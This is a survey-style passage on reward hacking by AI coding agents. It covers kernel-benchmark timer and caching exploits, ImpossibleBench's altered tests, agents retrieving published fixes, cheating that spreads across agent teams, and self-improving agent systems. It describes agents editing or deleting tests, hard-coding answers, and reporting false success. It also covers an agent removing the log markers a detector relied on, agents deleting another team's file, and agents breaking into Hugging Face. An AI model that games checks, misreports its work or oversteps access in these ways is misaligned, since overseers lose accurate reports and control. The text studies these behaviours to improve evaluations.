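The earlier study also tested a simple remedy. The researchers showed the model the history of its attempts, with the code changes and scores, and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, they included its criticism in later prompts. They tried running this review at random after each step, with various probabilities, and also after every new best score.

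| When the model reviewed its work | Reward hacking, KernelBench | Reward hacking, ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| 20% chance | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A 15% chance of review helped with kernels while 10% and 20% did not, which is hard to explain, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense as a policy, because an exploit would first show up there. This policy cut the KernelBench rate by 19 points but raised the ALE-Bench rate by 21 points.

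The review did not change the score, so the search still favoured whichever version did best on the visible measure. A model that recognised an exploit could at most steer later attempts away from it. By contrast, the reviewing agent in Vesper could bar a suspect program from having descendants.

Reviewers can also detect less by reading the code in ALE-Bench. They can see from the code that a kernel switches off gradients, but a scheduling program that happens to suit the visible cases looks much like one that suits all of them. Reviewers can only tell these two programs apart by testing them on more cases.

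### Repairs to the kernel benchmarks

The Stanford lab's update added more varied random inputs and longer tasks, since some of the original ones finished so quickly that the time to start a kernel swamped the time it ran. It also recommended comparing each result with what the hardware can physically do. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. An NVIDIA H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in question, so the job needs at least

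137 × 10⁹ / (990 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.00014 seconds,

or about 0.14 milliseconds. Any kernel that reports a shorter time has skipped some of the work or fooled the timer. The lab warned that new exploits appear after each patch, often harder to detect than the last.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built this limit into the score. Their benchmark, from NVIDIA, has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. If T is a kernel's running time, B the time of an already optimised baseline and L the estimated physical limit, the score is

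(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L)).

With a limit of 50 milliseconds and a baseline of 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that takes 50 scores 1. Under a plain speedup score, a kernel with a faked time of 1 millisecond would appear to be 100 times as fast as the baseline, and any search would strongly favor it. With the limit, a time below 50 triggers an inspection, but a faked time of 60 would still get through. The limit can also be wrong, because NVIDIA's tool calculates it from the size of the data and ignores any patterns in the values that a legitimate program might use.

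When Lin and colleagues ran their own optimising agents on the benchmark, their checks flagged 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels calculated the answer during the correctness check and returned a stored copy during timed runs. Others replaced the timing function. The evaluator now gives the kernel fresh copies of its inputs at new memory addresses for each timed run, checks that the submission hasn't altered the timing functions, and has a language model read the code.

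Another repair, *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Meta and Stanford, addressed the inputs and the baseline. It describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench's random inputs were all between 0 and 1. The kernel checked whether its input had the same dimensions as the test inputs and, if so, returned it unchanged. This was correct for every test input and apparently 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

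Changing the input dimensions would not have caught the kernel, because it switched to a correct calculation for other dimensions. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions and changed the values, testing each kernel on the original inputs, on those inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on those inputs with their signs reversed. The reversed signs caught most of the kernels that failed, much as the century years did in the leap-year suite.

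To make the comparison fairer, they also turned on a PyTorch setting that the original benchmark had left off. The setting takes one line of code and lets recent NVIDIA processors multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision. Without it, a kernel could look fast just by using this hardware feature. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than PyTorch's. None of the seven models did better.

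Most of that fall came from the fairer baseline, not from exploits. On tasks that combine several operations, the baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and adding the new inputs lowered it only to 0.85. On single operations the new inputs mattered more, lowering the average from 1.37 to 1.17 before the baseline changed. A slow baseline can thus inflate a score more than cheating does. Zhang and colleagues then had two language models read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and manual review confirmed four as exploits. However, the models that wrote the kernels had only one turn per kernel, with no feedback to guide a search.

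Live competitions have the opposite problem, because they have many entrants and their evaluation code is public. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a defence that combines fixed rules, physical speed limits and a language model that reads submissions. When the model was confident that it had found a new exploit, the developers turned the finding into a rule that takes little compute to run. The rate of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% to 0.37% across three competitions. These rates count only detected hacks, and entrants may have changed their behaviour for other reasons, but with tens of thousands of submissions on either side of the comparison, chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop.

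### Gaming or ability

Zhao and colleagues write that a positive gap reflects an agent gaming its tests, but their inspection of the programs does not support so strong a claim. They sorted the programs into genuine solutions, programs whose features did not work together, programs that failed on edge cases, and deliberate exploits, which were rare. They also write that the agent that wrote the database with separate handlers was not deliberately hacking.

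Honest mistakes can produce large gaps without any gaming. Suppose a program handles every feature correctly on its own, and any two features have a 90% chance of working together. A test that combines four features involves six pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the program passes with a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Its gap would be 47 points, close to Claude Code's. Stronger models have smaller gaps, which also fits this explanation, since they would make fewer mistakes when combining features.

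The database task suggests something in between. Most of its gap disappeared once the visible tests covered combinations, so the agents seem to have already had the ability. Without those tests, they passed every visible test and had no failure to fix. They still neglected a written requirement, which a conscientious programmer would not do, but stopping at a full score is different from memorising the answers. Testing the label fairly would require a human baseline, like the students in Smith and colleagues' study, with programmers building some of the same systems from the same visible tests.

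A model's tendency to game a task is also related to its ability. *Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write GPU kernels, reports that a small model often copied the PyTorch reference instead of writing a kernel. It could rarely write a correct one, so the copies were probably the only attempts that earned any reward, and training reinforced them. A more capable starting model did this less, but it still gamed the task by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the slow ones to PyTorch, until the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's operators.

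The right remedy depends on why the agent failed the hidden tests. Combined tests can help an agent that stopped early, and a better model can help one that could not do the work, but neither reliably stops an agent from storing answers or tampering with a timer. Hidden tests alone can't identify the cause, because a lookup table and an unfinished compiler both fail them, so identifying it requires reading the code. On GSO, a benchmark for speeding up real software, Shetty and Jain (2025) added a language model to check the code against a list of criteria, and found that up to 30% of one model's attempts were exploits that the correctness tests had missed. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found that hidden tests added little to a model judge.

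## ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench Pro: altered tests and fetched answers

*ImpossibleBench* is a benchmark that detects cheating without anyone having to read the code. It takes existing programming tasks, changes the tests to contradict the specification, and tells the agent to follow the specification. An agent can pass only by disobeying that instruction, so the pass rate is the rate of cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

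### Tests that contradict the specification

The tasks come from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems. Each task has two altered versions. For the leap-year function, the "one-off" version might change the test "2024 true" to "2024 false" and leave the other tests unchanged. The "conflicting" version would keep "2024 true" and add "2024 false".

Many ordinary functions pass the one-off suite, such as one that applies the Gregorian rule with an exception for 2024, but none of them behaves as intended. The conflicting suite requires both true and false for the same year, so no ordinary function can pass it. An agent can pass it only by interfering with the tests or the comparison, or by writing a program whose output for the same year changes between calls.

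Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the developers' fix and an empty patch against each altered suite. Both should fail, so the researchers discarded any suite that either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the one-off suites and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. This check confirms that the developers' fix fails the new test, but not that the bug report rules out what the new test requires. Bug reports omit many details, and programmers often learn them from the tests, so some agents that passed a one-off suite may have thought they were meeting an extra requirement. This explanation doesn't apply to the conflicting suites, because their tests contradict each other.

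### Rates for the models of 2025

ImpossibleBench tested eight models current in 2025. The agents could read and edit the tests, although their instructions forbade editing, and could submit up to ten times, with feedback on each failure. On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, the pass rates were 76% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for o3. On the conflicting tasks, they were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3.

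The rates were far lower on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. A contest problem has a precise statement and a single file, so the contradiction is probably easier to notice. More capable models generally had higher rates, though Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 had lower rates than the older Sonnet 3.7.

There were four kinds of violation. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or code that counted how often a function had run and changed its output based on the count. A few redefined equality so that a comparison with any expected value would succeed. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14% of their violations. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

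These violations differ in how much harm they would do. In one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, Sonnet 3.7 fixed the bug correctly, confirmed the fix with its own script, and worked out that the altered test was wrong. It then reversed the test and admitted this in its final summary. It had disobeyed instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a flawed one, but the code was right and a maintainer might well have made the same edit. In a task from Django, GPT-5 created an error code that compared as equal to any text, which could cause bugs wherever the software used that error code. The benchmark's rates count each case as one violation.

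### Instructions, access and permission to stop

The rates above come from the strictest prompt, which the researchers worded to minimise cheating. In it, they told the agent to examine the tests critically, not to shape the code around them, and to stop and explain if any contradicted the specification. The looser prompts contained little more than an instruction to implement the specification without modifying the tests. The researchers also measured the effect of letting the agent stop the task by asking for a human to intervene.

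| Change, on the conflicting tasks | GPT-5's rate before | GPT-5's rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Permission to stop, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The loosest instructions asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass every test, which was impossible. Part of the drop from 92% probably came from removing that contradiction. On the same problems, the strict version lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%, so the wording worked better for some models than for others. None of the wordings made a statistically significant difference to scores on the original, solvable problems.

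Letting agents stop also cut o3's cheating rate on SWE-bench from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Without that option, an agent that reported the flaw still had to take its remaining turns, each starting with another message that its code had failed. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

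Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Most of the remaining passes came from programs written to cope with unexpected inputs, which is further evidence that a pass is not always a deliberate violation. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that let agents solve ordinary tasks as well as before but stopped them from editing the tests, which helped most with models like Opus 4.1. Agents could still write code that recognised a test.

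### Judges that read the code

*EvilGenie* gave agents contest problems that were mostly solvable. Its 154 hard problems also come from LiveCodeBench, and nine were ambiguous or had faulty tests. One of the nine asks for any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions, but for the input 1 its test accepts only (20250126, 1), one of a vast number of valid pairs.

The researchers ran three commercial agents: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 sound problems, Codex wrote stored answers into its program in 0.7% of cases, Claude Code in 2.1% and Gemini CLI in none, though Gemini CLI once altered the test file. On the nine defective problems, Codex did so in four cases, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the contrast fits the finding in *ImpossibleBench* that agents cheat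 much more when no honest solution can pass the tests.

The researchers withheld up to ten tests per problem. On the sound problems, nine programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Only two of these were reward hacking. Four were honest attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly, and three used a rule of thumb that worked on many inputs. Three other rule-of-thumb programs also passed every hidden test, because the problem's tests were poorly chosen.

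A language model that read the problem and the finished program did much better on clear cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Human reviewers checked its verdicts only on programs that at least one method had flagged, plus a few others, so an exploit that every method missed would probably not have been counted.

Violations are harder for a judge to catch in larger tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, where every pass was a known violation, two Claude models acting as judges caught 86% to 89% of the violations on contest problems. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One violation that Opus 4 missed was in a Django task to replace two outdated option names. Opus 4.1 first wrote code that preferred the new names, as the task required. When that code failed the altered test, Opus 4.1 changed it to prefer the old names and described this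 as backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

### Sessions with real users

Altered tests show what agents do when a task is impossible, but not how often that happens in practice. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions for Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents. A language model judged each session against detailed criteria and counted misconduct as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences.

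Of the public sessions, 1.8% contained severe misreporting of success, and 1.9% contained a severe attempt to weaken monitoring or review without the user's permission. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.1% and zero. The combined misreporting rate is about 1%, but the difference between the two sets matters more than the average. The two sets came from different users, projects and mixes of models, and Zhang warns against using the data to compare models.

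In one public session, a user asked an agent to update some integration tests. When one kept failing, the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its reasoning, adding that "most of the core functionality remains intact", and then reported the integration tests as converted, with a green tick. By then the code compiled and passed linting, an automatic check for common mistakes and style, but neither check can reveal a missing test.

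### Rates at the end of 2026

The rates in *ImpossibleBench* and *EvilGenie* are for 2025 models. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The tracker's front page gives results for some of the newest models, and other results come from a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

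| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates among the 20 models. The order of the lowest rates means little, because each rate is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a rate of 0.8%. The difference between 4% and 50% is much too large to be explained by a few runs of one scenario.

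The drop from GPT-5's 76% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% does not measure progress, because the tests are very different. An agent in Gray Swan's test can usually succeed honestly, and the test covers more than exploiting an evaluator. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

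Other results from 2026 fall between these extremes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to skip a verification step or tamper with the scoring, and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had to find hidden strings of text in simulated computer systems. According to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in the largest share of runs, 14.1% (67 of 475), and Claude Mythos Preview in the smallest, 7.8%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models would not admit to cheating when the institute asked them afterwards.

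Counting cheats on solvable tasks normally depends on a judge, which has the weaknesses that *ImpossibleBench* found. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids the need for a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. An agent that ignores the shortcuts can still solve the tasks for full marks.

### After a colleague's cheat is accepted

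An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may cheat more often in a team. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments at Harvard Business School with 20,111 agents, using problems modelled on *ImpossibleBench*, and reported them in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the test.

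When agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence was true and the rule against cheating was still in place, but the agents behaved as though the sentence had weakened the rule.

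Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw one of these cheats also cheated. Labeling a cheat as rejected can remove the sign of approval, but the record still shows agents a method that works.

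This matters for evolutionary searches, which routinely show a model the best programs so far. The scheduling exploit that Oved and colleagues found may have spread through imitation as well as selection. Vaid's results suggest that it is better to remove an exploit from the model's view, as Vesper does, than to leave it in the archive with a lower score.

Warnings from honest colleagues helped if they came early. After a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. The habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation, 70% cheated again on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had an empty record. The habit mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's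 notes.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites another study in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### Correct programs that the agent looked up

A correct program can also get a misleading score. SWE-bench and its successors use real bugs that developers have already fixed, and the fixes are often public. OpenAI had seen fewer signs that models had memorised fixes on SWE-bench Pro, but an agent can also look them up.

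Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding model, Composer. An AI auditor read the full record of 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without knowing which had passed. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's later history, which the benchmark's files still contained.

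Cursor then removed that history, blocked the internet except for installing software packages, and ran the models again.

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |

The score fell less than the 63% might suggest. That figure implies that about 55% of all attempts passed with a retrieved fix and about 32% passed without one. If the second group still passed under restricted access, Opus must also have earned about 41 of the other 55 percentage points by solving problems itself. That is roughly three-quarters of the work it had looked up, so the original score misrepresented how the agent worked more than how much it could do.

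Restricting access could also have hurt honest work, for example by cutting the agent off from documentation. That effect was probably small, because the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The gaps also depended on the instructions, and Jain notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when Cursor told it to keep working without stopping. In *ImpossibleBench*, permission to stop reduced cheating.

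Hidden tests catch wrong patches that pass a weak suite, but they cannot detect a retrieved fix, because it is correct and passes any number of tests. Evaluators can detect retrieval only by checking the record of how the agent worked or by comparing its results with those from runs where it had no access to the fix.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for existing answers by giving them new problems in an environment that contained no solutions. Nearly every model still searched for one, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that models learned to do this during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, in environments where they could find the answer. Models may also search mostly on hard problems simply because they look for help once their own attempts fail.

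### Looking up a fix as ordinary engineering

A human programmer who finds a bug in a widely used library will also normally check whether someone has already fixed it, and copying the official fix is usually safer than writing a new one. A retrieved fix is not a shortcut by the definition used for Claude's compiler and the database with separate handlers, because the program does what the customer wants. On this view, the agent did its job well and the fault lies with the evaluation, which was never clear about what it measured.

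The best evidence for this view comes from *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), which tested three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The standard instructions neither allowed nor forbade looking for the solution elsewhere, and agents with internet access tried to use outside or remembered solutions in 61% to 90% of their attempts. The rate fell to between 10% and 14% after the researchers added an instruction to solve the problem independently, without using later versions of the code or remembered fixes.

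| Pass rate on one attempt | Standard instructions, internet open | Standard instructions, internet closed | Told to work independently, internet open |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.6% | 71.2% | 73.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 87.7% | 75.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 76.9% |

The instruction lowered the scores to about the same level as closing the internet did. It also reduced attempts to retrieve answers, whereas agents with the internet closed and the standard instructions kept trying about as often as before, sometimes by writing out code they remembered from training. Most of the retrieval therefore seems to have happened because the rule against it was unstated, and stating it takes little effort.

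Jain accepts much of this. Cursor advises teams to decide what behaviour they want to measure, design the environment around it and describe the set-up when they report a score. Some evaluations might reasonably leave the internet open, to test how well an agent uses everything around a real project. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise gives evaluators some of the responsibility, since they increasingly need to think about loopholes in their tasks as models get better at solving problems.

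The defence is weaker when the score is used to predict how an agent will perform on other code. An agent bought to fix bugs in a company's private code will have no published fix to copy. For that company, 73.0% is the better estimate of Opus 4.8 Max's ability, and 87.1% is misleading even though every retrieved patch was correct. Any search that selects agents by their scores would also favour the ones best at finding published answers.

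The defence also does not cover everything the agents did. In one of Cursor's cases, the agent obtained the hidden test files and wrote the expected error message into its program, which programmers would not call research. Agents in Gui's experiment also looked for hidden tests. In Ludwig and colleagues' experiment, roughly one attempt in eight still involved a prohibited source after the agents had read the rule against it. The 2025 models in *ImpossibleBench* often broke an explicit instruction.

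In the clearest case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to do this mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers.

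## Self-improving agents: the scores that select them and the evaluators they write

A coding agent is a program made up of a language model and ordinary code that gives the model tools, selects its input and stops it when it has finished. An agent can edit this code like any other, so a search for better programs can become a search for better agents. A weak evaluation suite then does more damage, because the agents it selects write the next ones.

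The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical self-improving agent, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to a real agent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses benchmark results instead of proofs.

### An archive of coding agents

The search began with one simple agent, which could run shell commands and view or overwrite files. The language models stayed fixed, and only the code around them changed. Each of the 80 rounds had the same steps:

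1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high benchmark scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The system tests the child on ten benchmark tasks, and on more if it does well.
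5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A low score therefore makes an agent less likely to have children but does not remove it. Two agents in the line that led to the best agent scored lower than their parents. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

The best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20% for the starting agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features included a tool that replaces a piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that makes several attempts and has a model choose the best. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the gains were not specific to one benchmark. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5%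 of the SWE-bench tasks, while the starting agent solved 19%.

### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a different goal, finding agents that did not report made-up command results. When its context grew long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one log, it listed six tests and reported that all had passed, but it had not called a tool.

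When an agent really used a tool, its code added markers to the log. A model that invented a tool call tended to copy the markers too, so their detector looked for them in the model's own text. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log with no invented calls, and then up to 1 more if the model used a tool every time the agent called the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, so the maximum was 2.

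Agent 96 made genuine partial progress and scored 1.67, equivalent to full marks on two tasks and 1 point on the third. Its ancestors had improved the logging to make invented tool calls easier to detect, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool call from the output when the tool had not run.

Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the original agent. The second change replaced the markers with a new log format, despite instructions to leave them alone. Without the markers, the detector would find nothing even if the model was still inventing tool calls. A comment in the new code describes the change as recording tool calls in a "structured format", so it could look like tidying up, and the model may have intended it that way. Either way, the search would favour agent 114 over agent 96 as a parent.

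The agents could not see the scoring functions while they edited their code. The researchers report that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, though they give no rates. Agent 114 still got past a detector it had never seen. The detector was outside the agent's control, but it read a log produced by code the agent could edit. Making the evaluator read-only, which stops agents from altering a user's tests, would not have helped, but having the sandbox around the agent write the log probably would have.

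### One cycle of the Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the agents but kept the benchmark fixed. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) searches over evaluators as well. Its name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

Each entry in this system's archive is a shared workspace that holds agents for the task, evaluators to judge them, and a "meta-agent" that edits all of this code, including its own. When the task is to write scientific papers, the agents are writers and the evaluators are reviewers that accept or reject a paper. One cycle runs as follows:

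1. The system freezes one reviewer.
2. The frozen reviewer judges papers from the writers in the archive, and the system records each verdict. Meanwhile the meta-agents create new workspaces, with new writers and new reviewers.
3. The system scores the new reviewers on an anchor, a fixed set of trusted answers that the agents cannot change. Here the anchor is 100 papers by people, half of them accepted and half rejected.
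4. At a checkpoint, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. The old one stays if there is a tie.
5. If the reviewer has changed, the system erases every result that depended on the old one, and the next cycle begins.

The fourth step uses a cautious estimate of each reviewer's accuracy, so that a reviewer does not win through a short lucky streak. For a reviewer that has been right S times and wrong F times, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a success rate. A reviewer with five right answers out of five gets about 0.61, and one with 90 out of 100 gets about 0.84.

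The last step is necessary because verdicts from a lenient reviewer and a strict one are not comparable. In an experiment without it, old verdicts accumulated, the ranking of agents barely changed after a replacement, and replacements eventually stopped. Results from ordinary tests stay in the archive because no reviewer affected them.

The agents could edit prompts, tools and even the meta-agent's instructions, but not the code that ran the search and kept the scores. The anchor, the budget and the checkpoint schedule were also fixed. Meta-agents saw results only on a training portion of the data. Results on a second portion determined which agents and evaluators survived, and the researchers kept a third portion for the final measurements.

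### A limit on how much worse a new evaluator can be

Let Q(e) be the exact accuracy of evaluator e on the anchor. The system usually has only an estimate of it. Suppose every estimate is within η of the exact value, and the evaluator with the highest estimate wins. Iacob and colleagues prove that

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

Suppose η is 0.03 and the old evaluator has an exact accuracy of 0.80. Its estimate could be as low as 0.77, so a challenger with an estimate of 0.78 could replace it even if the challenger's exact accuracy is only 0.75. Accuracy would then fall by 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.06. The limit is 2η because the system may underestimate the old evaluator by up to η and overestimate the new one by up to η. If the system checks every candidate on the whole anchor, η is zero and each replacement improves accuracy on the anchor.

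The proof shows that the new evaluator is within 2η of the best candidate, which rules out losing 0.06 at each of ten replacements. Displaced evaluators stay in the archive, so the system can bring back a good one. In one run it made 11 replacements with only eight different reviewers.

The limit applies only to accuracy on the anchor. It does not cover the new programs or papers that the search produces, which may be unlike anything in the anchor.

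### Two tasks out of 28

The researchers compared the system with a search whose evaluators stayed fixed. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, they used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The best Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75% for the best coder from the fixed-evaluator search. On Polyglot, with an older model, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%.

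The first difference is 23 against 21 on DeepSWE, which had only 28 held-out tasks, and the second is 119 against 116 out of 166. The researchers ran each kind of search once per benchmark, and another run could easily change results this close. The Red Queen coder also led at the medium and high reasoning settings, but on the same 28 tasks.

Better reviewing is also unlikely to have produced the DeepSWE result. The coding agents had the benchmark's own tests, and the reviewer's verdict was an extra signal. Iacob and colleagues compared the verdicts with the test results and found that every reviewer before the last had accepted more than 80% of the failing patches. The best coder appeared while one of these lenient reviewers was in place. A more likely explanation, which the researchers also suggest, is that work on reviewers and coders overlaps. In that run, 83% of the accepted code changes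 affected code that both used.

The last reviewer was much stricter. On 337 patches that an earlier reviewer had judged, it accepted 19% of the failing ones, down from 85%, but only 47% of the passing ones, down from 89%. This may be a side effect of how the system chose it. On DeepSWE and in paper writing, the system collected the work that a displaced reviewer had accepted and gave later reviewers credit for rejecting it, though some of those patches were presumably correct.

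### Papers that only models have read

Paper writing has no test suite, so the reviewers were the writers' only source of scores. Each final writer produced 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of existing ones, and a panel of four reviewers judged them. The average acceptance rate was 21.8% for the writer from the fixed-evaluator search and 40.5% for the best Red Queen writer. Finding the best Red Queen writer took about five times as much compute as finding the fixed-evaluator writer, but another writer from the same Red Queen run reached 38.8% and took a similar amount of compute to find as the fixed-evaluator writer.

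| Reviewer on the panel | Accuracy on papers by people | Accepts, fixed-evaluator writer | Accepts, Red Queen writer at similar cost | Accepts, best Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt published by Sakana AI | 63% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Reviewer from HyperAgents, an earlier system | 73% | 12% | 43% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 88% | 64% | 81% | 86% |
| Reviewer from the Red Queen search | 80% | 10% | 29% | 31% |

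The last reviewer evolved in the same run as the Red Queen writers, so it might favour their work. Without it, the fixed-evaluator writer averages 25.7% and the best Red Queen writer averages 43.7%, so most of the advantage remains.

The other three reviewers are not independent judges either, because all four ran on GPT-5.5, the model that also wrote the papers, and differed only in their instructions and surrounding code. No human reviewed the papers. The initial writer had no tools for running experiments, so it could make a paper more convincing but could not do the research. The results show that the Red Queen writers were better at satisfying GPT-5.5 under several sets of instructions, but not whether their papers were better science.

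The comparison may also overstate the system's advantage. The fixed-evaluator search appears to have used the Sakana prompt as its frozen reviewer, and that reviewer accepted 1% of the papers from the search's final writer. An evaluator that rejects nearly everything gives a search almost no basis for telling better candidates from worse ones, so a less strict fixed reviewer might have narrowed the difference.

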